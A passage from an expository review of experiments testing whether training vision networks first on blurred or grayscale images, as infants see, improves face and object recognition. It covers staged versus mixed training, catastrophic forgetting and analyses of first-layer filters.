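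| Standard | Clear | Clear | Clear only |
| Blurred only | Blurred | Blurred | Blurred only |
| Reversed | Clear | Blurred | Blurred only |

Surprisingly, staged training worked across the range. The network could still recognize blurred faces after the second half of training, which consisted of 250 epochs of only clear faces. That half could have erased what the network had learned from blurred faces, just as the second half of reversed training ruined recognition of clear ones.

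The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) ranks staged training first, reversed training second and standard training last. This ranking makes sense only for performance across the whole range of blur, because on clear faces alone, standard training did better than staged training and reversed training did badly.

### Why larger receptive fields might help with faces

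Vogelsang and colleagues also found that after training that began with blurred faces, the filters in the first layer responded to coarser patterns and had larger receptive fields, meaning that they combined information from a larger part of the picture. Every filter has the same 22 × 22 window, so a larger receptive field comes from a broader pattern of weights inside the window.

The National Eye Institute reports that blurred pictures broadened the filters whenever they appeared in training, even if the blurred period was fairly short. Clear pictures did not shrink the filters afterwards. The researchers thought this persistence might explain why missing a few months of blur could affect a child for life.

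Faces matter to the argument because telling one from another depends partly on the distances between features. A unit that covers only a small patch can respond to the corner of an eye, but it takes a broader unit to respond directly to the gap between the eyes and the mouth. The idea also fitted the work of Witthoft and colleagues, who in 2016 attributed developmental prosopagnosia (lifelong difficulty recognizing faces) to a visual cortex that combines information over smaller areas than usual.

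This argument has a gap, because the first layer of a network does not have to be the one that combines distant parts of a face. The last few layers of AlexNet take in the entire picture, so a network with narrow first-layer filters can still learn to compare an eye with a mouth in those later layers. Broad first-layer filters are therefore evidence that early blur changes a network, but showing that the change improves face recognition requires a separate test.

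Reversed training also gives reason to doubt that broad filters are enough to make a network robust. If blur broadens filters whenever it occurs in training, reversed training should also have produced broad filters, yet that network failed on clear faces.

### A comparison with mixed training

Katzhendler and Weinshall's first objection was to the scoring. Vogelsang and colleagues had tested every network on faces at blur levels from σ = 0 (no blur) to σ = 4. The staged network was less accurate than the standard one on clear faces and scored higher only when blurred faces were included.

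Whether that makes it the better network depends on how often it will meet blurred faces. Let C be the standard network's lead on clear faces, B the staged network's average lead on blurred ones, and p the share of faces that are blurred. The staged network is more accurate overall when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard network leads by 4 points on clear faces and trails by 36 on blurred ones. Staged training then does better overall once more than a tenth of the faces are blurred. A plain average over five blur levels, only one of which is clear, sets p, the share of blurred faces, at 80%, which is high for a system meant to represent an adult with good eyesight.

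Katzhendler and Weinshall argued mainly that if blurred faces are common enough to belong in the test, they also belong in the later part of training. They therefore added a mixed schedule, in which every photograph appeared in both a clear and a blurred version throughout. This doubled the training set, but they kept the number of steps per epoch the same, so over 500 epochs the network saw each version about 250 times, as in staged training. The two schedules differed only in the order of the pictures. Because the experiment used only two levels of blur, mixed training also served as a shuffled control.

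The mixed network beat the staged network at every blur level, averaged over 10 runs. In this comparison, mixed training is therefore the better choice whatever the value of p, the share of faces that are blurred.

Pawan Sinha, the senior researcher on the 2018 experiment, had suggested that the findings pointed to "a superior strategy for training deep neural networks". For this network and these faces, staged training works better than training on clear faces alone if the network will have to recognize blurred ones. But mixing in blurred pictures from the beginning can work better still.

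The staged network did much better than the reversed network after seeing identical images, which had seemed to show that the human order was valuable. Once mixed training is included in the comparison, the better explanation is that networks tend to lose what they learned earlier. Staged training limits this loss, perhaps partly because of the broad filters, and mixed training avoids it.

### Adding a blurred phase before mixed training

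A baby cannot alternate between newborn and adult acuity, so mixed training is not a realistic model of infant vision. A defender of the hypothesis could accept that mixing works better for machines and still hold that a blurry start helps a child, whatever the child sees later.

Katzhendler and Weinshall tested a version of this claim. They trained one network for 500 epochs on a mix of clear and blurred faces, and a second for 250 epochs on blurred faces followed by the same 500 epochs on the mix. The second network had 50% more training, and the test included blurred faces like those in its extra epochs. It was still less accurate across the whole range of blur, including on blurred faces, in three runs of each schedule.

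Katzhendler and Weinshall suggest, as their paper's title indicates, that the blurred phase leads the network to a bad local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve although a better set exists elsewhere. The random weights at the start of training influence where a network ends up, and the blurred phase may replace them with a worse starting point. They found that the blurred phase does harm, but the local minimum is a guess about the cause, because they measured only accuracy and did not examine how the error changes around the final weights.

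This result is their strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because the two learners it compares differ only in their early training. But half of the later pictures were blurred at σ = 4, and an adult with normal eyesight does not see half of all faces at 20/600. The 2018 experiment blurred none of the faces in its second phase. The true share for a person must lie between zero and a half, and most of the blur would be milder than σ = 4.

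That range matters because the blurred start helped with blurred faces at one end and hurt at the other. If a network rarely meets blur later in training, an early blurred phase may still be its main source of practice. Katzhendler and Weinshall did not try a small share of blurred pictures, such as 5%, or find the point at which the early phase stops helping. Researchers would learn more about infants from such an experiment than from either extreme.

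### Blurred or shrunken test images

The next disagreement was about what blurred test pictures represent. According to Katzhendler and Weinshall, they were included because people have to recognize faces from far away, when little detail is visible.

But distance shrinks a face's image on the retina without blurring its outline. When a face is eight times as far away, its image is an eighth as wide. Katzhendler and Weinshall therefore replaced the blurred test pictures with shrunken ones. They reduced each face to between 90% and 12% of its width, centered it in a frame of the original size and filled the rest of the frame with zeros. The smallest faces were 12 pixels across and held about as much detail as full-size faces blurred at σ = 4.

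A blurred picture and a shrunken one can hold the same information about a face but require different filters. Suppose a person's eyes are 40 pixels apart in the original picture. Blurring leaves two dark smudges 40 pixels apart, which suit broad filters. Shrinking the picture to 20% of its width puts the eyes 8 pixels apart, and the whole face then fits inside a single 22 × 22 filter. To tell such small faces apart, a network needs filters that respond to fine patterns, which it can learn from clear pictures.

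The standard network beat the staged network at every size. Katzhendler and Weinshall also compared two networks whose training included shrunken faces. One spent 250 epochs on blurred faces and then 250 on clear faces, each of which had a 50% chance of being shrunk. The other spent all 500 epochs on this mix of clear and shrunken faces. The network without the blurred phase did as well or better at every size.

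This last comparison is less convincing than the one with mixed training, because the network that began with blur trained half as much on the kinds of pictures used in the test. Its lower scores could reflect less training on those pictures rather than harm from the blur. Training both networks for 500 epochs on clear and shrunken faces, with the blurred phase added to that total, would have removed the problem.

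Katzhendler and Weinshall are right that shrinking an image imitates distance better than blurring it, but they go too far in adding that blurred images are unlikely to matter to a mature visual system. Yoshihara and colleagues point out that adults see blur whenever their eyes are focused nearer or farther than the object, and in the far periphery of vision. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* notes that acuity falls steadily from the center of gaze outward, so every glance contains several levels of detail.

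A good test of adult recognition would therefore contain both small faces and blurred ones. Even so, the 2018 comparison favors a blurry start only if blur is common in the test and absent from later experience. If adults see blur every day, so do people who had cataracts as babies, and a network trained only on clear faces is a poor model of them. If adults seldom see blur, the staged network's advantage on blurred faces matters little.

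### Whether broad filters help with new tasks

Katzhendler and Weinshall confirmed that the staged network had broader filters than the standard one. They then tested whether those filters were useful for tasks that should require information from across an image.

The researchers used a method called feature transfer. A trained network, with its weights fixed, processes pictures from a new task. The activity in one of its layers describes each picture, and a much simpler classifier learns the new categories from these descriptions. If the classifier does well, the network must already have extracted something useful.

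The first new task was to recognize people who had too few photographs in FaceScrub to be included in the original training. Features from the standard network gave clearly better results than features from the staged network. Since σ = 4 is a severe blur and might produce filters too broad to be useful, Katzhendler and Weinshall repeated the test with staged networks that began with milder blur, down to σ = 1. The standard network still performed better, but the difference shrank as the blur became milder.

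They also tested both networks on 67 kinds of indoor scene and 102 kinds of flower, and the standard network's features transferred better to both. The scene result is more informative, because recognizing a kitchen or an office depends on both the layout and the individual objects, and because training on faces helped somewhat with scenes. It helped little with flowers, so there was little room for the two networks to differ.

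These direct tests of the proposed mechanism count against it. Early blur did produce broad filters, but those filters did not make the network better at tasks that seem to need them. Katzhendler and Weinshall infer that a network can learn how broad its filters should be if it sees clear images from the start. Someone could still argue, more narrowly, that broad filters help when the new images are themselves blurred or noisy. But the cataract patients had trouble with undamaged faces, which this narrower claim does not cover.

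### The reply and the later defense

Katzhendler and Weinshall published their criticism as a two-page letter, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019), in the same journal as the experiment. Vogelsang and colleagues replied there that year and have continued to defend the hypothesis. In *Butterfly effects in perceptual development*, a review of the evidence from children and networks, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) describe the limits of early perception as "scaffolds, rather than hurdles" and argue that these limits cause later abilities to develop.

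Vogelsang and colleagues have become more careful in describing the network result. In 2025, they wrote that the blurry-to-clear progression generalized best across blur levels when compared with "several non-developmental ones", at least for faces. That is accurate for the schedules in the 2018 experiment, but the comparison leaves out mixed training, which is also non-developmental and did better.

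Sinha had also urged caution in 2018 about treating networks as stand-ins for human vision. He thought the comparison was safest for the first stages of a network, whose responses resemble those of early visual areas in mammals. His view supports the finding about filters more than the finding about accuracy, which depends on every layer. Katzhendler and Weinshall conclude that this kind of simulation does not support the hypothesis, but they do not claim to have refuted it in humans. They suggest new biological experiments and more faithful models of the visual system.

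### Which network stands for which child

Applying the network results to children depends on matching each training schedule to a child's visual history. In the 2018 experiment, staged training represented a typical infant and standard training represented a child treated for cataracts, but neither is a close match.

A typical infant starts with blurred vision. Head-camera recordings also suggest that infants see faces most often while their sight is worst, since by the first birthday faces are in view for only about six minutes an hour. This favors including a blurred phase when training a network to recognize faces. But infant acuity improves gradually from 20/600 rather than jumping to perfect. If blur scales with acuity, a six-month-old's 20/100 vision corresponds to a σ of less than 1. Some blur remains for life, at the edges of vision and in anything out of focus. Of the training schedules,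 Katzhendler and Weinshall's blurred phase followed by mixed training is the closest to this development, though its mixture contains too much heavy blur.

Children treated in the first months of life are an even worse match for standard training. Maurer's group found that their sight starts out blurred and then sharpens, as in staged training. They differ from other infants because they first went through a period when they saw no patterns, and none of the networks had such a period.

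Children treated years after birth begin with much sharper sight than a newborn's, which standard training was meant to capture, but their acuity remains poor. The Project Prakash patients averaged 20/178, which corresponds on the same scale to a permanent blur with a σ of about 1.2. A network that represents them should train on mildly blurred faces throughout, and neither research group included such a schedule.

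Experiments with these networks also could not test the rival explanation, a critical period. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* links such periods to a brain that changes unusually easily early in life. Simulating one requires a learner that becomes less adaptable with age and receives blank input at first. Katzhendler and Weinshall report a single learning rate, 0.001, for their networks, so the training schedule did not give early experience more weight than late experience. Even if the standard network had failed every test, the result would have shown only that sharp early input is one possible cause of a deficit.

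The task also only loosely matched the patients' trouble with the spacing of facial features, because the networks were scored on naming 438 people correctly, whatever cues they used. To reproduce the deficit, researchers would need to show each network pairs of faces that differ only in spacing and pairs that differ only in features, and find that starting training on sharp images harms performance only on the spacing pairs.

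Evidence from infants themselves is scarce. *The Effect of Low Acuity in Infancy*, a brain-imaging project with 134 babies, notes that researchers had not tested whether low acuity affects how the human brain comes to represent what it sees. The project compares the babies' brain activity with activity in networks trained at six levels of blur, which is more direct than inferring a child's development from a network's accuracy.

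A network that starts with blurred faces can still recognize them after a long period of training on only clear ones. Katzhendler and Weinshall's criticisms don't undermine this part of the 2018 result, and their own replication supports it. But the effect may be limited to faces. In *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, Jang and Tong (2021) found that networks that learned faces stayed tolerant of blur, while networks that learned objects did not.

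## From faces to objects: blur-to-clear training from 2021 to 2024

Telling faces apart is an unusual visual task because all faces have the same parts in the same arrangement, and gradual changes in shading carry much of the information about their shape. Most other objects, such as teapots and trucks, vary far more. Between 2021 and 2024, four research groups tested whether starting training on blurred images also helps networks recognize ordinary objects.

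### The same schedule for faces and objects

At Vanderbilt University, Jang and Tong used the same staged training for faces and objects. One copy of AlexNet learned to name 395 people from FaceScrub, with about 117 training pictures of each. Another learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. All the pictures were grayscale and 224 pixels wide. The blur fell in five stages, from σ = 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0. Relative to picture width, the first stage was about as blurry as σ = 4 in the 2018 experiment. Each stage lasted 100 epochs for faces but only 10 for objects, because ImageNet has about ten times as many pictures per category. Control networks trained on clear pictures for the same number of epochs.

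After the first stage, the face network recognized heavily blurred faces but not clear ones. After the second, at σ = 4, it did well at every blur level, even on clear faces, which had not yet appeared in its training. The last three stages slightly improved its accuracy on clear faces and slightly reduced it at σ = 8. The finished network recognized faces blurred at σ = 12 and 16 better than the control did, although this was more blur than its training included.

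Unlike the face network, the object network lost its ability to classify blurred images as training moved to clearer ones. After the first stage, it correctly classified 19.2% of images blurred at σ = 8, compared with 0.1% by chance. After the next stage, at σ = 4, its accuracy on those images fell to 0.37%. Each later stage likewise erased its accuracy at the previous blur level, and the finished network was hardly better than the control at classifying blurred objects. VGG-19, a deeper network with more capacity, showed the same difference between faces and objects.

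Jang and Tong also tested 20 people on faces of 10 celebrities and another 20 on 16 kinds of object, showing each picture for 200 milliseconds. The staged face network came close to human accuracy on blurred faces. With objects, people still scored above chance at a blur of σ = 16, while the network trained on clear pictures was already near chance at σ = 4. Jang and Tong concluded that blurry vision in infancy is unlikely to explain why adults can recognize blurred objects.

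To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers measured which stripe widths each unit responded to most. In the face network, the preference for broad stripes held steady after the second stage in all five convolutional layers. The object network shifted toward finer stripes during training, and the receptive fields in its first layer shrank until they were no larger than the control's. The 2018 finding that clear pictures leave broad filters intact therefore holds for faces but not for objects.

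### Why clear images erase tolerance of blur

A training program changes the weights only to reduce the error on the pictures it is processing. Under cross-entropy, the usual error formula for classifiers, the upward push on the correct category's score is

push = 1 − p

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blur has just been reduced. The face network already gives the right name a probability of 0.95, so the push is 0.05. The object network gives the right category only 0.20, so the push is 0.80, or 16 times as large. Its weights will change much more. Once no blurred pictures remain in the training set, the calculation also ignores any harm those changes do to the recognition of blurred pictures. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting.

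Jang and Tong's training curves fit this account. By σ = 4, the face network classified nearly all of its training pictures correctly and had little left to learn. The object network was still improving slowly, and each reduction in blur exposed detail that helped it improve further. Jang and Tong infer that learning this detail overwrote the weights that had handled blur.

They attribute the difference to faces themselves, which a network can tell apart using broad patterns alone. Several controls support this explanation. Object photographs contain more fine detail than face photographs, but adjusting them to have the same average balance of coarse and fine detail did not prevent the forgetting. The type of category did not matter either. Networks that learned 116 dog breeds, 52 bird species or just the difference between animate and inanimate things all lost most of their tolerance of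 strong blur.

Another possibility is that the face network had memorized a small training set. The bird set was probably not much larger, since at ImageNet's usual 1,200 or so photographs per category it would hold about 60,000, compared with 46,000 face pictures. But the face network went through its pictures 100 times per stage, while the object networks went through theirs only 10 times. The bird network's accuracy was also low, so it may still have had a lot to learn at the end of every stage. A fairer test would train an object network at each blur level until its error was as low as the face network's before reducing the blur.

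### Keeping blurred images in the training set

If networks lose their tolerance of blur because blurred images disappear from training, keeping some of those images should preserve it. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) tested this at KU Leuven in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, training MobileNet, a 28-layer network, on ImageNet. They used filters that remove patterns finer than a chosen cutoff, rather than Gaussian blur. Their four cutoffs work out to 6, 18, 30 and 48 light-and-dark cycles across the picture. Staged training moved through the four filtered sets and then to unfiltered pictures. A cumulative schedule used the same order but kept some pictures from every earlier set. In its last stage, half the pictures were unfiltered and an eighth came from each filtered set.

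| Training | 6 cycles | 18 cycles | 30 cycles | 48 cycles | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 21% | 36% | 48% | 60% |
| Cumulative | 32% | 48% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

The staged network's accuracy on the blurriest pictures dropped to 0% as soon as the second stage began. In an easier test with 10 categories, it did no better on those pictures than the standard network, while the cumulative network beat 28 human participants by about 10 percentage points. However, the cumulative network lost nine points of accuracy on unfiltered pictures.

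Avberšek and colleagues found the forgetting odd, because a sharper picture still contains all the coarse information in a blurrier one. They suggest that when coarse and fine cues both predict the label, a network may strengthen one and suppress the other. They call the cumulative schedule "mixed training", but it begins with only the blurriest pictures, so we can't tell from it whether the blurred start contributed anything.

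Yoshihara and colleagues mixed blurred and clear pictures from the start of training. They trained AlexNet on 40,517 color photographs in 16 categories for 60 epochs, running each schedule eight times. In mixed training, half the pictures in every batch had a blur of σ = 4. Staged training began at σ = 4, reduced σ by one every 10 epochs and used only clear pictures for the last 20. As blur increased, the mixed network's accuracy fell much as it did for people who took the same test online. The staged network was only slightly better than the standard one, and it had no advantage with 1,000 categories.

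The forgetting did not depend on a particular learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The schedule cut this rate tenfold every 20 epochs, so it was a hundredth of its initial value while the pictures were clear. Using other starting rates or training for up to 120 epochs did not make the staged network more tolerant of blur.

Yoshihara and colleagues then checked whether the mixed network handled clear and blurred pictures separately or in the same way. They compared its activity for a clear picture and a blurred copy. The correlation in the first layer was 0.84, compared with 0.76 in the standard network. It stayed high through the later convolutional layers of the mixed network but fell in the standard one, so mixed training had produced features common to both versions of a picture.

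They repeated the comparison with a first layer whose filters were fixed to imitate the primary visual cortex. Mixed training still made the network tolerant of blur, and the common features emerged in later layers. The 2018 argument emphasized broad filters in the first layer. Such filters may help, but this result shows that a network can become tolerant of blur without changing its first layer.

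The tolerance carried over only weakly to new categories. When the researchers left out the blurred pictures of one category, the network classified 19% of its blurred test pictures correctly, about three times the chance level. When they did the same for half the categories, accuracy on those categories was 5%, slightly below chance. Mixed training also did not help the network recognize objects partly hidden behind gray tiles, which people do well by using the overall arrangement of the visible parts.

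Defenders of the adaptive initial degradation hypothesis can object that these networks forget more readily than brains do. Yoshihara and colleagues acknowledge that a staged network might match a mixed one if it were protected against forgetting, for example by replaying earlier images or by making weights that matter for early learning harder to change, which they liken to a critical period. But people may not need such protection, because they continue to see blur as adults. Jang and Tong note that the eye takes about 200 milliseconds to refocus when a person looks at something nearer or farther away. On this view, adults tolerate blur because of this continued exposure, regardless of what they saw as infants.

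### A blurred start for recognizing clear images

Early blur might also make a network better at recognizing clear images. Omisa Jinsi, Margaret Henderson and Michael Tarr of Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (2023). They focused on basic-level categories, the ones people name in everyday speech, such as "dog" rather than "Yorkshire terrier". Members of a basic-level category tend to have similar outlines but different colors and textures, so hiding the fine detail might make the category easier to learn.

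The researchers trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 basic-level categories. Training lasted 300 epochs of 50,000 images each. In two conditions, the blur's σ fell from 5 to 0.25 over the first 50 epochs, either by the same amount each epoch (linear) or fastest at the beginning (logarithmic). A third condition had no blur. The researchers ran each condition 10 times in grayscale and 10 times in color.

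On grayscale images, the networks that began with blur were more accurate, and they stayed more accurate long after the blur was removed. The benefit was more consistent with the linear schedule than with the logarithmic one, though the two did not differ significantly. On color images, early blur made little difference. The researchers suggest that color gives a network another easy cue, so it relies less on shape.

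The researchers then trained the same networks for another 150 epochs on clear ImageNet pictures. The grayscale networks that had started with linear blur still outperformed those trained without blur, both on basic-level categories and on finer ones such as dog breeds. The gain on finer categories was unexpected because these depend more on small details. The researchers' explanation is that a network can learn breeds by refining what it has already learned about dogs.

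The linear schedule is less realistic than the logarithmic one because a steady fall in σ does not produce a steady rise in acuity. If acuity is inversely proportional to σ, it only doubles in the first 25 epochs of linear blur, then rises about tenfold in the next 25. Jinsi and colleagues expected the logarithmic schedule to work better because it more closely imitates the development of children's acuity, which rises at a roughly constant rate according to a finding they cite. One explanation they offer for why it did not work better is that it removed the blur too quickly.

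The benefit also depended on training without a scheduler, which most training programs use to reduce the learning rate as training proceeds. In initial tests with a scheduler, all the networks performed similarly whether or not they had begun with blur, so the researchers left it out. They also chose a 50-epoch blurred phase because it gave the most robust results among pilot runs of 50 to 300 epochs. Choosing the length this way may make the effect look more dependable than it is. They argue that infants, like networks without a scheduler, learn slowly and have more room to benefit. But someone building a classifier with ordinary color images and a scheduler has little reason to begin with blur.

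This experiment measured accuracy on clear images after the blurred phase ended, so it is consistent with the findings about forgetting. Together, the studies suggest that early training on blurred images can sometimes produce useful features that last, even if the model loses the ability to recognize blurred objects. The comparison had no shuffled control, so it does not show that the order of the images caused the gain.

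### Training on many blur levels at once

After finding that staged training failed with objects, Jang and Tong dropped the blur-to-clear order. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), they trained eight kinds of network, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-101, on grayscale ImageNet pictures for 70 epochs. They trained a standard version of each network and two versions with different mixtures of blur.

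The weak mixture approximated how often adults encounter out-of-focus objects. Jang and Tong used recordings of where people looked, and how far away things were, as they walked around, ordered coffee and made sandwiches. From these they estimated how blurred an object is just before a person looks at it. About 69% of the training pictures were clear, 21% had a blur of σ = 1, and fewer than 1% had a blur of σ = 4 or more. This mixture is much closer to ordinary adult vision than the half-and-half mixture that Katzhendler and Weinshall used for faces. The strong mixture used σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 equally often, to represent the coarse vision away from the center of gaze.

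The strong mixture raised shape bias above 60%, while the weak one increased it only slightly. Yoshihara and colleagues, whose heaviest blur was half as wide, had also found only a small increase. A large shift toward shape therefore seems to require severe blur, and even then networks remain well below the human level.

On an extended ImageNet-C with 19 kinds of damage, blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14. The strong mixture helped with blurred test pictures, as expected, but also with random pixel noise, file compression and pixelation, none of which appeared in training. It did not help with fog, frost, snow, or changes in brightness and contrast. The result for simulated fog counts against a suggestion by Avberšek and colleagues that training on filtered images might help self-driving cars in fog, since fog also hides fine detail. Blur training may have failed there because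 fog reduces contrast too.

Blur training slightly improved accuracy under adversarial attacks. When attacks could change each pixel by at most ε = 0.001, about a thirtieth of the common 8/255 limit, average accuracy was 19.6% with the strong mixture and 13.6% with standard training.

Jang and Tong also asked whether blur makes networks more like brains. They used recordings from macaque monkeys viewing clear pictures of objects. For each neuron, they fitted a formula that predicted its response from the activity in a network layer, then tested the formula on new pictures. The strong mixture improved predictions for the first two visual areas, V1 and V2. Neither mixture improved them for V4 or the inferotemporal cortex, the later areas most closely tied to recognizing objects. In human brain scans, the improvement also extended to later object areas when the researchers pooled clear and filtered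 pictures.

In *The Effect of Low Acuity in Infancy on Developing Ventral Visual Stream*, Dineen, O'Doherty and colleagues (2024) found that brain activity resembled the activity of networks trained on heavy blur more closely in two-month-olds than in nine-month-olds or adults. This suggests that poor acuity affects how young infants represent objects, but the similarity had weakened by nine months, so it is not evidence that the effect lasts.

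### What later work revised

The 2024 experiment left open whether other kinds of severe image damage would work as well as blur. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on blur, random noise or simulated bad weather. They then compared the networks with people who watched heavily degraded pictures gradually become clear until they could name the object. Blur training helped most broadly, improving tolerance of both blur and noise. But networks trained on noise matched people's thresholds most closely, and strong noise helped much more than mild noise. Part of the benefit that Jang and Tong credited to blur may therefore come from how much information it removes.

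Other researchers have returned to the developmental order and reported success with objects. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* describes networks that learned without labels from videos of objects, with different combinations of blur-to-sharp images, grayscale-to-color images and continuous motion. All versions became more robust at recognizing objects. Lu and colleagues obtained robust object recognition from labeled images by developing acuity, contrast and color together. The failures of 2021 and 2023 therefore apply to one kind of training, in which a network learns from labeled photographs of objects and only the blur changes.

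## Starting without color: what early training leaves in a network's filters

Networks trained on blurred images of objects and then on clear ones tend to overwrite what they learned from the blurred images. The effects of early training without color seem to last longer. A network that begins with grayscale images keeps many filters that don't respond to color, and it can still recognize objects when their colors are missing or changed.

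### Networks that start in grayscale

Vogelsang and colleagues ran their 2024 color simulations to explain why late-sighted patients seemed to depend on color, a finding that Wallis and Martin have since disputed. The simulations do not use the patients' scores, so they are separate evidence about networks. The researchers trained three copies of AlexNet to recognize objects. The first was trained on grayscale images and then color images, roughly matching a typical infant's visual experience. The second was trained only on color images, to match the experience of a child who gains sight with a mature retina. The third was trained on color images and then grayscale images.

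The gray-to-color network recognized objects in both color and grayscale images and handled other changes in color, according to MIT News. The color-only network did well with ordinary color images but poorly with grayscale images and those whose hues the researchers had shifted. Accounts of the color-to-gray network differ. MIT News reports that it was worse than the gray-to-color network at identifying black-and-white objects. Yale Scientific's *Hue’s the Thing…* reports that it became very good at identifying grayscale images but could no longer identify color ones well.

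A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* (November 2025), may explain the discrepancy. The researchers trained AlexNet on ImageNet for 100 epochs, switching between grayscale and color halfway, and repeated each schedule from three random starts. The color-to-gray networks varied much more from run to run than the others.

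The gray-to-color networks again generalized better than the color-only and color-to-gray ones. The follow-up also included networks trained only on grayscale images, and these generalized well too, even though color images were new to them. A color photograph contains the same pattern of light and dark as its grayscale version, so a network that has learned to use only that pattern works just as well when color is added. Much of the tolerance therefore seems to come from learning without color. The later color training mainly needs to preserve that tolerance, although the researchers cite earlier results in which gray-to-color training beat grayscale-only training on some images and on tasks other than recognition. None of the follow-up's schedules interleaved grayscale and color images, so it does not show that the grayscale images have to come first.

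### Why the filters stay colorless

A little arithmetic shows why grayscale training produces colorless filters. At each pixel, a first-layer filter has three weights, one each for red, green and blue. The pixel contributes

response = w_R · R + w_G · G + w_B · B

In a grayscale image, R, G and B all equal the gray value g, so the filter's response is (w_R + w_G + w_B) · g, and only the sum of the weights matters. A filter with weights of 1, −1 and 0 responds differently to red and green, but its response to every gray pixel is zero. Because each weight multiplies the same g, training changes all three by the same amount at every step. The differences between the weights, which make a filter sensitive to color, stay at their small random starting values, so the filter develops a strong pattern of light and dark but almost no preference for any color.

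The three weights could diverge once the network sees color images, but they mostly don't. According to MIT News, the researchers think this is because the network already has a strategy that works. Measurements in the follow-up suggest it may also be because early layers settle sooner than later ones, even when the learning rate stays constant. The later layers therefore probably adjust the most when the images change.

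In the follow-up, the researchers also tried to imitate a critical period, which the 2018 blurred-face experiment had not done. They cut the learning rate to a tenth or a hundredth of its earlier value when the images switched from degraded to full quality, so that later images changed the weights less. After a tenfold cut, 86 of the 96 first-layer filters were less colorful than the same filters in a network trained at a constant rate. The effect on blur was much weaker, with only 57 of 96 filters ending up coarser, compared with about 48 expected if the cut had made no difference.

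In the blur experiments, a falling learning rate improved accuracy on degraded images by at most six percentage points, and the gains with color were similarly small. Networks that had never had a degraded phase also improved slightly, which suggests that part of the benefit came from better optimization. Shortening the degraded phase, or reducing the blur and the learning rate gradually, changed little. Critical periods could still play a larger role in children, because a lower learning rate is a crude model of a maturing brain, which also prunes connections and insulates nerve fibers.

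With blur alone, staged training gave better overall results on clear and blurred objects combined than standard or reversed training. This is more favorable than Jang and Tong's finding, but the networks were still far from fully tolerating blur. The researchers acknowledge that mixed training has worked better for objects.

### Coarse and colorless together

Newborns' vision lacks fine detail and color at the same time. In 2025, Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that this coincidence helps produce the division between the two main pathways that carry signals from the retina to the brain. Cells in the magnocellular pathway have large receptive fields, are mostly insensitive to color and respond best to rapid changes. Cells in the parvocellular pathway have small receptive fields, and most respond to color. Researchers associate the magnocellular pathway with the overall arrangement of a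 scene and the parvocellular pathway with its details, though both contribute to most visual tasks.

The proposed explanation is that cells whose preferences form in the first months of life become tuned to the blurred, nearly colorless input available then and develop into magnocellular cells, while cells whose preferences form later can use detail and color. The researchers tested whether a network with no built-in pathways would divide in a similar way.

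The researchers trained AlexNet on ImageNet with 48 first-layer filters of 22 × 22 pixels. The staged and standard schedules both lasted 200 epochs, and the staged one switched halfway from grayscale images blurred at σ = 4 to clear color ones. They ran each schedule from five random starts. The images were 227 pixels wide, so the blur relative to image width was less than half as strong as in the 2018 face experiment. But removing all color went further than simulating a newborn's vision, since most newborns in *Systematic measurement of human neonatal color vision* could tell a large red patch from gray.

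The researchers gave each filter a score for fineness and another for color. For fineness, they broke the filter down into striped patterns of different widths and averaged their frequencies, giving stronger patterns more weight. For color, they compared the red, green and blue weights at each pixel:

x = R − (G + B)/2

y = (√3/2) · (G − B)

colorfulness = √(x² + y²)

A pixel with equal weights for red, green and blue has a color score of zero, while one with the red-versus-green weights of 1, −1 and 0 has a score of 1.73. Each filter's score was the average over roughly the most colorful tenth of its pixels, so that a filter with one small patch of color would still count as colorful.

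In the standard network, the two scores had no clear relationship, except that a few filters were both fine and colorless, which matches neither pathway. The staged network had a cluster of coarse, colorless filters, like magnocellular cells, which remained after 100 epochs of training on clear color images. Its other filters were more varied, and the researchers compare them to the parvocellular system, which also contains different kinds of cell.

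The researchers stress that coarseness and lack of color did not have to go together, since training could have made some filters coarse and others colorless. But in the first phase every filter received input that was both blurred and gray, so any filter that settled then and changed little afterwards would be both coarse and colorless. The cluster is therefore good evidence that early filters persist, and their persistence alone may explain it.

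The pattern also appeared with AlexNet's original 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels instead of the enlarged ones, with half as many epochs and with a falling learning rate. It also held when the training schedule changed. In one variation, the images gained color after 50 epochs but stayed blurred for another 50, which is closer to human development. In another, the clear phase lasted twice as long as the blurred one. In a third, half the filters could not learn until the clear phase began.

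These filters lasted, but the first-layer filters in Jang and Tong's object network shrank back to normal, and this difference is harder to explain. Jang and Tong spent only 10 epochs at each blur level and used grayscale images throughout, so the filters here could have lasted because of the longer first phase or the added switch from grayscale to color. No one has varied these two factors separately in the same network.

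### Removing the colorless filters

The staged network also had a higher shape bias than the standard one. To test whether the coarse, colorless filters were responsible, the researchers deleted filters from the trained networks by setting the filters' weights to zero. Deleting fewer than 25% of the filters, starting with the least colorful, eliminated the staged network's shape bias. Deleting the same share of the most colorful filters had much less effect. The results were similar but slightly weaker when the researchers chose filters by coarseness instead of color.

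*An account of the genesis of the parvo- and magnocellular division* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, gives figures for deleting 10 of the 48 filters. The last column below shows the shape bias calculated from those figures with the usual formula.

| Network | Answers that matched the shape | Answers that matched the texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
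| Standard | 22.4% | 23.4% | 0.49 |
| Staged | 31.1% | 10.0% | 0.76 |
| Staged, without the 10 least colorful filters | 7.8% | 4.3% | 0.64 |
| Staged, without the 10 most colorful filters | 23.4% | 10.2% | 0.70 |

Staged training raised the number of shape answers but reduced texture answers by more. The staged network named either the shape or the texture in 41% of the images, compared with 46% for the standard network. Its higher shape bias therefore comes more from ignoring texture than from recognizing shape.

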